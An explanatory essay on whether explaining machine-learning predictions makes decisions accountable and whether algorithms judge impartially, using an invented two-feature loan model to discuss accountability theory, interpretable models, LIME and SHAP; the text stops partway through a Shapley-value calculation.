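# Explaining machine-learning predictions, and whether algorithms judge more impartially than people

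## What is being claimed, and what do the terms mean?

Machine-learning models are computer programs that find patterns in past records and use those patterns to make predictions about new cases. The models help banks decide who gets a loan, employers decide whom to interview, courts decide who gets bail, and hospitals diagnose patients. People often make two claims about these models. The first is that explaining a model's predictions makes the resulting decisions trustworthy and makes someone accountable for them. The second is that algorithms are more impartial than people because they have no prejudices and do not get tired.

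### One applicant and one small model

The bank in this invented case uses a model with only two inputs, or features, each a yes/no question. Does the applicant have a steady job (J)? Has the applicant recently missed a payment (M)? A yes counts as 1 and a no as 0. Half of the population has a steady job, half has a recent missed payment, and the two are independent: knowing one answer gives no hint of the other. The model computes

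score = 40 + 30J − 10M − 20JM

and the bank approves everyone with 50 points or more. The product JM equals 1 only for somebody with both a job and a missed payment. That makes four kinds of applicant, each a quarter of the population.

| Steady job (J) | Recent missed payment (M) | Score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 40 | refusal |
| 1 | 0 | 70 | approval |
| 0 | 1 | 30 | refusal |
| 1 | 1 | 40 | refusal |

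The applicant, who has a steady job and a recent missed payment, scores 40 and gets no loan. Because of the last term in the formula, a missed payment lowers the score by 10 points for a person without a job (from 40 to 30) and by 30 points for a person with a job (from 70 to 40).

An algorithm could have produced the bank's formula. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two algorithms that people tend to confuse: a "trainer", which works through past data, and a "screener", which the trainer produces and which scores new applicants. Here the trainer would receive the records of former borrowers, including their jobs, their missed payments and whether they repaid. A person has to specify what it should predict, such as repayment on time or profit for the bank, and how to measure its errors. The trainer then adjusts the four numbers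 in the formula until the scores fit the past outcomes as closely as possible. The screener applies these numbers, without changing them, to people who were not in the records.

The score is a prediction, and the decision to refuse the loan also depends on the bank's choice of 50 as the minimum score. If the minimum had been 40, the applicant would have got the loan, and three quarters of the population would have qualified instead of one quarter. Jasmine Leonard, writing for the Royal Society of Arts in 2018, proposed calling such systems "prediction engines", since in most cases a person uses the prediction to decide. But *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) relays a warning that people may "rubber stamp" what the computer has prepared because they lack time, context or skill, and adds that some may follow it to reduce their own responsibility.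 Following a model's output when it is wrong is called overreliance. For example, a loan officer overrelies on the model if they know that the missed payment was the bank's own mistake but still refuse the loan because the score is 40.

Anyone can work through this model with a pencil, but real models are harder to follow. Thirty yes/no features already allow more than a billion kinds of applicant, and a large model may pass its inputs through millions of numbers that have no meaning individually. Researchers call such a model a black box, and publishing all its numbers would not make it understandable. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that, in general, nobody can determine what an algorithm will do by reading its code, and one has to run it. Interpretability, the degree to which a person can understand how a model arrives at its outputs, also depends on how many features the model uses. Ribeiro,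 Singh and Guestrin (2016) point out in *Why Should I Trust You?* that people cannot follow even a plain sum of weighted features once hundreds or thousands of features contribute.

### The claim about explanation

*Towards Responsible AI* (2025) states a typical version of the first claim. It says that AI without explainability remains a black box that is "difficult to audit, improve, or justify", and that explainability lets developers build systems that "foster trust, enable human oversight, and ensure accountability". Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017) make a more modest case in *Accountability of AI Under the Law*. They argue that explanation can help to prevent errors and increase trust, and that in a dispute it can show whether a decision-maker used some criterion properly. They treat it as one of several tools for accountability.

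Ribeiro and colleagues worry that people will not use a model they do not trust. They distinguish trusting one prediction enough to act on it from trusting a model enough to deploy it. In their example, a model predicts flu, and an explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. A doctor can check this against medical knowledge. The paper also describes a case in which patients' ID numbers happened to correlate strongly with the diagnosis in the training data. An explanation that listed the ID number as a reason ought to make the doctor trust the model less. So the defensible version of the claim is that explanations help people trust the right predictions, and an increase in trust is not enough to show this.

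Doshi-Velez and colleagues define an explanation as a description, in terms a person can follow, of how a decision-maker got from particular inputs to a particular conclusion. They want it to answer at least one of three questions, all of which the loan applicant could ask. The first is what the main factors were. A feature attribution answers this by giving each input a number for its share in the prediction. The second is whether a different fact would have changed the outcome. A counterfactual explanation answers this by identifying such a change. With no missed payment, for example, the applicant would have scored 70 and received the loan. The third is why two similar cases came out differently, or two different cases came out alike. The applicant might ask how much a steady job counted, since somebody with no steady job and no missed payment also scores 40.

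For the small model, the formula supplies the answers. For a black box, a separate method has to construct them after the model has made its prediction, and the result is called a post-hoc explanation. An explanation is faithful if it is accurate about what produced the output, and it can be plausible without being faithful. A letter that gave low income as the reason for the refusal would sound plausible but be false, since the model has no income feature. A subtler error would be to say that the missed payment took 10 points off the score, because 10 is the number in front of M, when for this applicant it took off 30. Ribeiro and colleagues accept that only a complete description of a model could be completely faithful to it, and they ask only that an explanation match the model's behaviour in cases close to the one being explained.

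Even a faithful explanation, which establishes that the missed payment made the difference, can fail to address the applicant's complaint. Whether a missed payment *should* make the difference, or should count three times as much against people with jobs as against people without, is a question of justification, meaning the reasons why a decision, or the use of a model, is acceptable. Explanation and justification are easy to confuse. Doshi-Velez and colleagues remark that people generally take an explanation for a decision to mean "the reasons or justifications for that particular outcome", but then adopt a definition that covers only the process.

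The applicant might also want to use an explanation for several purposes. Recourse is information on what to change to get a better decision next time. Here, the applicant could wait until the missed payment is no longer recent and apply again. Contestability is the ability to show that the past decision was wrong and have somebody review or reverse it. If the applicant can prove that the payment arrived on time and the bank's record is mistaken, M becomes 0 and the score becomes 70. Accountability is a relation in which the bank must give an account to someone who can question it and impose consequences, so providing explanations is not enough to make the bank accountable.

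### The claim about impartiality

In *Fair, transparent and accountable algorithmic decision-making processes*, Lepri, Oliver and colleagues (2018) cautiously suggest that algorithms may decide more objectively, and so perhaps more fairly, than people influenced by "greed, prejudice, fatigue, or hunger". Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar at Harvard, makes a bolder claim in *Overcoming Cognitive Bias with Algorithms* (Blog of the APA, 2023), writing that an algorithm outperforms bail judges because "it is less biased, and it is not at all noisy". Leonard extends the claim to prediction engines in general, calling them "inherently less prone to bias" than humans because computers lack the cognitive biases that humans must constantly fight.

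Leonard infers an absence of bias from an absence of *cognitive* bias, and whether that follows depends on what impartiality means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002) quotes John Stuart Mill, for whom impartiality as a duty of justice means being "exclusively influenced by the considerations which it is supposed ought to influence" the case. In *Justice and Morality*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart divides justice into a constant precept, "Treat like cases alike", and a varying criterion for which likenesses matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the precept to Plato and Aristotle. Hart argues that the precept is "an empty form" without the criterion, because any two people resemble each other in some respects and differ in others.

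Impartiality therefore has two parts: consistency, which means treating like cases alike, and relevance, which means giving no weight to what should not count. A decision-maker can have one without the other. The small model is consistent because everybody with a steady job and a missed payment scores 40. If the bank subtracted 15 points from anyone who lives on a certain street, the model would be just as consistent, since every resident would lose the same 15 points, but it might then fail on relevance.

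Brad Hooker, in *When Is Impartiality Morally Appropriate?*, distinguishes applying a rule impartially, which means being guided only by the distinctions the rule marks as relevant, from assessing the rule impartially. He imagines a man who applies a code of rules even-handedly but pushed for that code because it favours his own group. Hart likewise observes that officials can justly administer an unjust statute. A fixed formula is good at impartial application because it scores friends and strangers by the same rule. It removes discretion from the scoring, but discretion remains in the data entry. When recording whether an applicant has a "steady job", one clerk may enter a 1 for a freelancer with ten years of regular clients where another enters a 0.

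With these two parts in hand, it is easier to separate three things that people often call "bias".

A cognitive bias is a systematic error of judgement caused by something irrelevant, such as an arbitrary number or the wording of a question. Sunstein's examples include judges who are more likely to release defendants who look tidy in their mugshots. A loan officer who favoured tidy applicants would also be relying on something irrelevant, and could err in the same direction every time.

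Noise is unwanted variation between judgements of the same case. If one officer approves the applicant and another refuses, or if the same officer would approve in the morning and refuse in the afternoon, the bank's decisions are inconsistent, even if nobody is prejudiced.

A group disparity is a difference in outcomes or error rates between social groups, whatever its cause. Suppose there are two equally large groups, and 70 per cent of the first have steady jobs but only 30 per cent of the second do. Half the people in each group have missed payments, regardless of whether they have steady jobs. The model does not use group membership, yet it approves 35 per cent of the first group and 15 per cent of the second. Its decisions involve no noise or cognitive bias. Whether they are unfair depends on where the difference in jobs came from and whether steady jobs deserve the weight the model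 gives them. As Kleinberg and colleagues stress, a disparity does not show that anyone has discriminated. It could come from the screening rule, the outcome the training algorithm was set to predict, the choice of inputs, or disadvantages that arose before anybody applied.

The bank also cannot remove the disparity without losing some consistency. Lepri and colleagues contrast group fairness, one version of which requires the same approval rate in every group, with individual fairness, which requires similar treatment for people who are similar with respect to the task. To approve a quarter of each group, the bank would have to turn away some people in the first group who scored 70 and lend to some in the second who scored 40 or less. This treats like cases differently if the two features capture everything that matters about an applicant, but it may correct for what the features miss if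 they do not.

So a model without cognitive biases can still produce group disparities and give weight to the wrong things. Its freedom from noise is also limited, because equally accurate models can give the same person different predictions. This is called predictive multiplicity. Suppose exactly half of the past borrowers with a steady job and a missed payment repaid their loans. A model that approves all such people and a model that refuses them all would make the same number of mistakes, so the records give no reason to prefer either. The model the bank chooses will give an applicant the same answer every time, but that answer may depend on a nearly arbitrary choice between models.

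### Why the two claims pull against each other

Asking for an explanation can seem pointless to people who believe that algorithms are impartial, and some evidence suggests that this belief weakens scrutiny. In *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination* (2022), Bigman, Wilson and colleagues told 230 Americans about a company that hired almost no women as software engineers because women consistently received lower ratings when applications were screened. Some participants read that a human resources specialist did the screening, and others that a self-learning algorithm did. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated the specialist's objectivity at 25 and the algorithm's at 51. In a second experiment, with 770 participants, moral outrage averaged 73 toward the human and 61 toward the algorithm.

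These are reactions to a short invented story, and the gap in outrage is moderate. The first batch of participants in the second experiment did not clearly show the gap, and the researchers then enlarged the sample, registering the change publicly in advance. The gap recurred in five further experiments on race, age and gender. The participants were right that an algorithm does not dislike women, but wrong to conclude from its lack of ill will that it is objective. Bonezzi and Ostinelli (2021) found something similar, and suggest that people expect algorithms to be less biased because they think algorithms apply rules blindly, regardless of who is being judged. This treats applying rules consistently as if it meant that the rules used only relevant factors. This belief also made people less willing to act against outcomes that might be discriminatory. *The Algorithmic Blind Spot* (2026) describes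 a wider danger, that a reputation for neutrality can hide the value judgements that went into a system's design.

Yet nobody can know that a model is impartial without examining it, and some of the strongest advocates of algorithms insist on this. Kleinberg, Sunstein and colleagues call it "naïve – even dangerous" to equate "algorithmic" with "objective". Their optimism depends on regulation. An algorithm has no ulterior motives, but the people who choose its data, inputs and target can go wrong, so they want the law to require those people to keep records. An investigator with the records and the model can change one feature of an applicant, run the screener again and see how the result changes, which is impossible with a loan officer.

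Leonard thinks it is enough to compare predictions with what actually happened, a simpler test that requires no access to the code or the training data. This test is unavailable for the refused applicant, because the bank made no loan and nobody will find out whether the applicant would have repaid it. Where outcomes are available, the test measures only accuracy. A person's street might predict repayment rather well and still be something the bank should not consider.

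## Why would explaining a prediction make anyone accountable for it?

People who link explanation to accountability seldom spell out the steps in between. For the loan applicant, the argument might go like this:

1. Anyone who makes decisions that seriously affect other people should have to answer for them.
2. To answer for a decision is to give reasons for it.
3. An opaque model hides the reasons for its predictions from the applicant, and often from the bank too.
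4. An explanation of the prediction reveals those reasons.
5. Somebody who knows the reasons can act on them, for instance by correcting an error, changing the rule or penalising the bank.
6. Therefore, explaining its predictions makes the bank accountable for its decisions.

Premise 1 is a moral claim. Premise 2 is partly a definition and partly a moral claim, since people can disagree about who should receive the reasons and how good they have to be. Premises 3, 4 and 5 are empirical, and may be true of one bank and false of another. Premise 3 is false of the two-feature model, because anyone can read its formula. Premise 5 is false wherever nobody has the power to make a bank reconsider.

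Another problem is that the word "reasons" changes meaning. In premise 2 it means a justification for the decision, but in premises 3 and 4 it means whatever produced the score.

### Information, discussion and consequences

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) divides accountability into three phases. First, an actor, such as the bank, has to inform a forum, such as a court, a regulator or a journalist, about its conduct, which often includes explaining and justifying it. The forum can then question the actor about whether the information is adequate and the conduct legitimate. Finally, the forum may pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences such as a fine, bad publicity or a veto of the decision.

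Scholars have disputed whether the last phase is essential. Bovens thinks it is, because the possibility of consequences distinguishes being held to account from volunteering information. Nobody has to be punished, and the forum does not need formal powers. Many ombudsmen, for example, cannot impose sanctions but still get people compensated. But publishing information is not enough, since it does not guarantee that anyone in particular will examine it.

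Suppose the bank correctly tells the applicant by letter that the missed payment took 30 points off the score. The letter provides information and helps with the discussion, because the applicant now knows to ask why a missed payment takes three times as many points off for people with jobs as for people without. But somebody at the bank still has to answer that question, and the letter does nothing to bring about consequences if the answer is poor. So an explanation supplies at most the first two phases. If the bank sends such letters as a courtesy and can stop whenever it likes, it is not accountable in Bovens's sense, which requires an obligation to give the account.

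Busuioc (2020), in *Accountable Artificial Intelligence*, applies the three phases to public bodies whose officials use algorithms to inform their decisions. The actors here, the people who build, buy and use the system, have to account for how the algorithm reached its output and what part that output played in the official's decision. Explaining the score covers only how the algorithm reached it. If a loan officer could have overridden the 40 points and chose not to, the formula does not show why.

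### Why would the bank owe the applicant reasons?

Few people would reject premise 1, but philosophers defend it for different reasons, and those reasons affect what kind of explanation the applicant can demand.

*The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh, 2022) discusses a model that Washington, D.C. used to evaluate its teachers and help decide whom to fire, as part of a school reform that began in 2009. The model was complex and proprietary, and teachers who lost their jobs could find nobody to explain why. Vredenburgh argues that people in this position lack "informed self-advocacy", a group of abilities that includes having a say in the rules, working out how to meet them, and holding decision-makers to account for mistakes. These abilities matter most in institutions that people cannot reasonably avoid and in which others have authority over them. For explanation to be a right, it must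 also protect these abilities better than the alternatives do, without imposing too great a burden.

Vredenburgh wants explanations to help people plan ahead and object to decisions. To plan, they need to know the rules and the general causes of the outcomes that the rules reward, such as what tends to help borrowers repay. To object, they need to know the relevant rule and the main reasons for it. Neither requires a reconstruction of how the model processed one person's data, which is what most explanation software produces.

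An Australian welfare algorithm looked for overpayments by spreading each person's yearly income evenly across the year. Somebody who earned 2,000 dollars a fortnight for six months and nothing for the next six would appear to have earned 1,000 dollars every fortnight, including those in which they rightly claimed benefits. Vredenburgh reports that once campaigners had publicised the method, people could correct mistaken debt notices without knowing the details of their own calculation.

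Most people need more than evidence of wrongdoing to challenge a decision, although such evidence is easier to provide than an explanation. Evidence was enough in the case of Kyle Behm, who had a diagnosis of bipolar disorder. He applied for a series of low-skill service jobs in 2012 and 2013, and every employer turned him down. Nobody explained the rejections to him, but a friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result, on a personality test, and his father used this to file a discrimination complaint. But his father was a retired lawyer, as Vredenburgh points out. Most applicants who learn that an employer rejected them over a credit score would not know what the employer thought the score measured, or that the score may be a bad measure of it. They need the employer's reasons for using the score, and free expert help in assessing those reasons.

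Cordasco and Véliz, writing in the *Journal of Business Ethics*, argue that self-advocacy alone cannot support a general right to explanation. An explanation is useful for self-advocacy only if it tracks the truth and others can check it. They argue that these requirements conflict with accuracy in "open-ended" settings, where decision-makers have to discover the right criteria rather than set them in advance. Choosing someone for an unprecedented job is plausibly such a setting, while checking whether a claimant earns less than a fixed amount is not. If they are right, a general demand for detailed explanations would make many decisions worse. They accept that decision-makers sometimes owe such explanations, but on grounds of legality, fairness or trust. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, are also sceptical of a general right, which they consider often unnecessary,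 unfeasible or poorly targeted.

Vredenburgh can accept part of this criticism, because the proposed right covers only high-level rules and allows more abstract explanations when an institution distributes benefits. The disagreement remains over high-stakes decisions that impose harms or withhold entitlements. For these decisions, Vredenburgh would rule out a procedure so opaque that people have no chance to learn how to comply with it, even if this means losing some accuracy.

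In *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason*, Binns (2017) points out that the applicant might reject the bank's reasons, whether the bank cites the past success of its machine-learning technique, the scientific rigour of its credit test or even divine providence. If the bank's standards prevail, accountability becomes a formality, but if the applicant's prevail, anybody can veto even the most accurate and ethical system. Binns's solution is public reason, the idea in political philosophy that those who exercise power over others must justify it by principles that all reasonable people could accept. This constrains applicants too. If a landlord's algorithm stops favouring a certain religion, tenants who benefited from the old bias have no legitimate complaint.

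Public reason easily rules out divine providence as a justification. It is less helpful with the 30 points, because reasonable people disagree about whether a correlation in past data is a good enough reason to refuse someone a loan. Binns does not claim to settle what the shared principles are and expects people to keep disagreeing about them. But the proposal requires the bank to justify its decision, and if the bank can say only that a neural network produced the score, "we may decide that their justification fails by default".

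The philosopher Seth Lazar bases the demand for explanation on power. According to Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, Lazar argues that AI systems create new power relations and intensify old ones, and that power must be legitimate as well as beneficial. Explanations help people counter the power they are subject to. On this view, the bank would owe the applicant an explanation even if its model made the best possible decisions. Someone who values explanations only for catching errors would see no need for one in that case.

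### A rule can be clear and still be unjustified

A bank that published its formula would satisfy premise 4 completely, but it would not meet the demands of Vredenburgh, Binns or Lazar. As Stoyanovich, Van Bavel and West report in *The imperative of interpretable machines* (2020), existing law distinguishes explaining an outcome from explaining the logic that led to it. The legal scholars Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas argued in 2018 for also explaining why the rules are what they are. An applicant can see from the formula that borrowers lose 30 points for a missed payment. The bank might have set that penalty because borrowers with jobs who missed payments really did default more often, because it used data from an unusual recession, or because somebody mistyped a number. The formula would look the same in each case. Stoyanovich and colleagues add that when a model gets its rules from data,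 justifying the rules requires justifying the choice of data.

In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) use a distinction from the philosophy of action between motivating reasons, which move somebody to act, and normative reasons, which count in favour of the act. For example, John donates blood because he wants to find out whether he has a contagious disease and knows that the blood service will test for it. His motive explains the donation but does not justify it, because he could have gone to his doctor without putting anyone at risk. Babic and colleagues conclude that people affected by algorithms need normative reasons, and that a reliable model can deserve trust without an explanation if its use is justifiable.

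They compare this to an appeal court, which assesses the reasons in a trial judge's opinion and does not investigate what actually motivated the judge. But they concede that evidence of a bribe would be relevant. This exception matters for algorithms because a good justification can fail if it has too little to do with how the decision was made. If the bank gives excellent reasons for penalising missed payments, but its model in fact subtracts points for living on a certain street, the bank has justified a rule it does not use.

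So the argument can be repaired, but only by requiring more. The bank has to describe its rule accurately enough for the applicant to tell that the rule produced the decision, and then give reasons for having that rule. Explanation software can help describe the rule, but people at the bank have to give the reasons.

### Is proven accuracy enough?

The medical ethicist Alex John London argues that explanations should not take priority over accuracy in medicine. Doctors have often used treatments without understanding why they work, and London thinks it would be wrong to hold AI systems to a higher standard. Buijsman quotes his warning that insisting on explainable systems can harm "patients whose diseases go undiagnosed" if those systems are less accurate. Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma similarly argue that a doctor may rely on an opaque system that recommends chemotherapy doses if the system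 is reliable. By reliability they mean more than a good test score. A system that inferred criminality from photographs of faces would be unreliable however well it scored, because experts know that facial structure does not indicate criminality.

Maya Krishnan's *Against Interpretability* (2020) extends this case beyond medicine. Krishnan considers three purposes for which people might need to understand a model, and argues that other methods serve each of them. As Buijsman summarises the argument, a decision-maker can be justified in relying on a model because it is reliable, investigators can detect discrimination from the distribution of outcomes, and a decision-maker who disagrees with the model needs to know only which features it considered.

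London's analogy is persuasive for diagnosis, where patient and doctor both want the right answer and later tests often show whether they got it. It is weaker for lending. The bank chose what its model should predict, and a more accurate prediction of profit may not help the applicant. The bank also cannot check whether its refusals were right, because refused applicants never get the chance to repay. And if Lazar is right about legitimacy, even perfect validation would not remove the duty to explain the model's decisions.

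Buijsman argues that explanations matter even if one cares only about outcomes, because an accurate model does not guarantee accurate decisions. Schemmer and colleagues (2023) asked people to judge whether hotel reviews were deceptive, showed them the output of a system that was right 86 per cent of the time, and let them change their answers. The participants finally got 53.9 per cent right, compared with 55.5 per cent for a control group without the system. When they disagreed with the system, they usually stuck to their own answer. This is a good reason not to judge a model by its accuracy alone, but only weak evidence that explanations matter. Buijsman admits that the usual types of explanation have done little to improve such results, though a few studies had more success with explanations designed to make the output easier to check. A bank could also avoid the problem by letting the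 model decide alone.

Buijsman's other argument, about correcting mistakes, would apply even if decisions were fully automated. Someone who accepts all the facts in a decision may still want to dispute the reasoning, but to do so they need to know what it was, and they can't learn that from accuracy figures.

Buijsman proposes keeping opaque models away from decisions that people are likely to contest. One health insurer automatically paid claims that a model scored highly enough, and an employee assessed the rest without the model's help. An employee therefore made every rejection and could explain it. Similarly, the bank could automatically grant loans to applicants who score above 50 points and pass everyone else to a loan officer. The officer would still know that the model had not approved these applicants, which might influence the result. But the proposal shows that decisions can be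 explainable even when the model is not, provided that a person makes them.

### Trust, and good grounds for it

London's argument also bears on the claim that explanations create trust. Babic and colleagues point out that people have trusted paracetamol for decades, although scientists still do not fully understand how it relieves pain. Understanding an algorithm can also reduce trust in it. They imagine a simple, transparent algorithm for allocating donor organs that uses all the right factors but treats patients slightly worse if they drive a red sports car.

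That loss of trust would be an improvement, because the trust was undeserved. Trust in a system is warranted only if there are good grounds for thinking that it does what people rely on it to do. A friendly letter from the bank could increase trust without providing any such grounds. Patients who understand nothing about paracetamol, on the other hand, have good grounds to trust it as long as regulators tested it properly. Babic and colleagues acknowledge that institutions can abuse this kind of trust. If nobody can question the regulator or punish it for careless testing, its approval gives patients less reason to trust the drug. So trust without understanding is reasonable, but it depends on institutions such as the regulator being accountable.

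Validation, audits and documentation can also provide such grounds, and each is good at a different task. Validation compares predictions with outcomes. It could show that 90 per cent of the bank's scores were right, but not whether the applicant's score was one of them. An audit looks for patterns across many applicants, and could reveal that the bank approves 35 per cent of one group and 15 per cent of another. Documentation records who chose the data, the target and the minimum score, and why, so it comes closest to a justification. Stoyanovich and colleagues propose standard labels for data and models, like nutrition labels on food, though they note that calorie labels do not always change what people eat.

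An explanation can also show which facts made the difference for one person. If the applicant's payment arrived on time, the case would at most appear in validation as one error among thousands, and the documentation might still be flawless. With an explanation, the applicant knows which record to check. Explaining one refusal is much less useful for detecting discrimination, which may be clear from a pattern of decisions but rarely from a single case. Vredenburgh observes that under American discrimination law, investigators first find a troubling statistical pattern, and the employer then has to justify its hiring practice.

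### Who should see what?

de Laat (2017), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making Based on Machine Learning from Big Data*, starts from the position that everybody should be able to see everything, from the training data to the finished model, and then considers what could go wrong. Publishing the training data would expose the people in it, and data brokers could resell what they found. Companies regard their algorithms as property, and since public authorities often buy their software from companies, this objection affects tax offices and border agencies too.

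People could also game a published model. Tax evaders who learned that large charitable donations attract inspectors would stop donating and keep evading. De Laat contrasts this with hotel-ranking websites, where publishing the criteria helps because owners who know that cleanliness counts will clean their rooms. Clean rooms are part of what makes a hotel good, whereas donations are only correlated with tax evasion. By this standard, the bank's steady-job criterion is fairly safe to publish, because an applicant who finds a steady job becomes better able to repay. Binns mentions online lenders that check whether applicants use capital letters correctly. An applicant who discovered this could fix the capitals without becoming more creditworthy. Secrecy helps prevent applicants from gaming such a criterion, but it is reasonable to ask whether a lender should use it.

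Another objection is that publishing a complex model may not help anyone understand it. De Laat therefore prefers models that are interpretable from the start, or at least wants complex ones to be explained afterwards, and would accept some loss of accuracy in return. To address the other objections, de Laat would give full access only to oversight bodies, which would be bound to secrecy. People affected by a decision would get a full explanation of it, which reveals little to anyone who wants to game the system.

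In Bovens's terms, this makes the oversight body the main forum. This arrangement suits problems that only show up across many cases, and it spares applicants from having to become experts. But applicants then have to rely on a body whose work they cannot see, and de Laat says that accountability would take place "behind closed doors". Individuals also need a way to act on the explanations they receive. Vredenburgh notes that someone denied state benefits cannot use an explanation to overturn the decision without an appeals process, and that an appeals process is of little use to people who cannot tell whether they have grounds to appeal.

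## How is a single prediction explained, and what does the explanation show?

The bank in the example can explain a refusal by pointing to its formula, but a bank whose model passes each application through millions of numbers cannot. That bank can either switch to a model people can read or keep its model and use separate software to explain each prediction afterwards. The best-known such software either gives every feature a number, as the methods LIME and SHAP do, or searches for a change that would have reversed the decision.

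### Models that people can read

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that institutions making high-stakes decisions should use models that people can read from the start. Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict whether the police will arrest someone again after release. COMPAS requires more than 130 pieces of information, and the company that sells it keeps the formula secret. An algorithm called CORELS used records from Broward County, Florida, to produce three rules that could replace COMPAS. The rules predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anybody with more than three. They predict no arrest for everyone else. The rules and COMPAS have similar error rates on the Broward County data.

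CORELS looks for the list of rules that minimises

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

where λ is the price of an extra rule. If λ is 0.01, another rule is worth adding only if it reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point. Trying every possible list would take far too long, so the algorithm relies on theorems that let it discard most of them without looking.

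A defendant can see that these rules count against young men, and can argue that sex should not matter. The rules also leave out the seriousness of the current crime, which a judge can see by reading them. Rudin notes that COMPAS leaves it out too, and suspects that many judges do not know this. Short rules also reduce the chance of clerical mistakes. If clerks mistype one entry in a hundred, more than half of all 130-item questionnaires will contain an error.

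The comparison with COMPAS shows that courts do not need a secret formula to predict arrests this well. But it does not show that three rules can match a large neural network, because experts designed COMPAS without machine learning, and Rudin says that it would be interpretable if the company published it.

Many researchers believe that readable models are usually less accurate. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) describes a tension between accuracy and interpretability, because complex models often do best on large datasets. Rudin calls it a myth that this trade-off is inevitable, particularly for tables of meaningful features, such as income or age. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the performance of different algorithms on a fixed dataset differed by at most 1 per cent. The team gained more from being able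 to read the models, which helped them find and correct errors in the data.

More recent comparisons are mixed. *XNNTab* (2025) reports scores on seven datasets, where 1 is the best possible score. On one of them, XGBoost, a program that combines many decision trees, scored 0.815, while logistic regression, which adds up weighted features, scored 0.782. On another, XGBoost scored 0.974 and logistic regression only 0.358. A single decision tree, which is a branching series of questions, scored 0.932 on that dataset, though a tree can contain far too many questions for anyone to follow. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) reports an average accuracy across 24 datasets of 82.7 per cent for XGBoost and 79.2 per cent for logistic regression. At a bank with 100,000 applicants, that gap would mean 3,500 more mistakes with logistic regression. But these experiments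 used fixed datasets, so they leave out the benefit that Rudin's team got from reading a model and then improving the data.

Readable models can also take more work to build. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) tested sixteen interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found that the methods designed to keep models short took significantly longer to train. Rudin accepts this extra work and thinks it is small compared with the harm a flawed model can do.

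The trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is real for some datasets and negligible for others, and nobody can tell which without trying interpretable models. Rudin proposes a rule that would force companies to try them, by banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker version would only require companies to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are.

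Rudin also objects to post-hoc explanations on logical grounds. If an explanation matched a model perfectly, people could use it instead of the model. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere, and one that agrees with the model in 90 per cent of cases is wrong in the other 10 per cent. Even an explanation that always agrees with the model can misrepresent how the model works. Race correlates with age and criminal record, so a substitute model could use race to reproduce the predictions of a tool that uses only age and criminal record. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica may have made this mistake when it approximated COMPAS with a model that included race and concluded that COMPAS depended on race.

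This is a good objection to explanations that stand in for an entire model, but it is weaker against narrower explanations. For example, "Without the missed payment, the score would have been 70" is true even though it leaves out most of the bank's formula.

### LIME: a simple model of the neighbourhood

LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced, approximates a black box only in the neighbourhood of one case. It does this in four steps:

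1. Make many altered copies of the case, for example by removing the missed payment or the job.
2. Run the black box on each copy and record its output.
3. Give more weight to the copies that most resemble the original.
4. Fit a weighted sum of a few features to the outputs, and present its weights as the explanation.

In the last step, LIME balances matching the black box closely near the original case against keeping the number of features small enough for a person to understand the sum.

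For the loan applicant, there are only four combinations of J and M to try. Suppose the software tries each once and divides a copy's weight by four for every feature in which it differs from the applicant. The best-fitting sum is then 52.8 + 14J − 26M. If the software weights all copies equally, the best fit is 45 + 20J − 20M. The missed payment therefore lowers the score by 26 points or 20, depending on the weighting somebody chooses, but removing it would raise this applicant's score by 30. For the applicant's own score, the first sum gives 40.8 and the second 45, while the bank's model gives 40.

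The trouble comes from the term −20JM, which makes a missed payment worse for people with jobs and which no plain sum can reproduce. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a faithful explanation of this form may not exist if a model is highly non-linear even close to the case. They suggest measuring how well the sum fits the altered copies and reporting the result to the user. Another problem is that LIME can try only a random sample of copies when a model has many features. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook the uncertainty introduced as LIME builds its explanation.

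LIME can nevertheless reveal serious faults. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a model to tell whether messages came from an online discussion group about Christianity or one about atheism. It classified 94 per cent of new messages correctly, but LIME showed that it relied on words like "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training messages, and 99 per cent of those were from the atheism group. The model had learned a quirk of the dataset that its accuracy score did not reveal, and it would have been much less useful on messages from anywhere else.

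### SHAP: dividing up the score

Lundberg and Lee's method, SHAP, uses an idea from game theory. When several people earn a profit together, each person's share can depend on how much they would add to every possible group of the others. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley found a way to average these amounts, and SHAP applies it to features instead of people.

To use it on the bank's model, we need the average score when we know only some of the applicant's features. If we know none of them, this is the population's average, 45. Among people with a steady job, half score 70 and half score 40, so knowing only J gives 55. Among people with a missed payment, half score 30 and half score 40, so knowing only M gives 35. Knowing both gives the applicant's actual score, 40.

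Write v(S) for the average score when we fix the features in a set S at the applicant's values. If there are n features, feature i receives the Shapley value

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S that does not contain i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The second bracket is the change in the average score when we add i to the features we already know. The first bracket is the share of all possible orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i. With two features there are two orderings, so each gets a weight of one half:

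φ(J) = ½ (55 − 45) + ½ (40 − 35) = +7.5

φ(M) = ½ (35 − 45) + ½ (40 − 55) = −12.5

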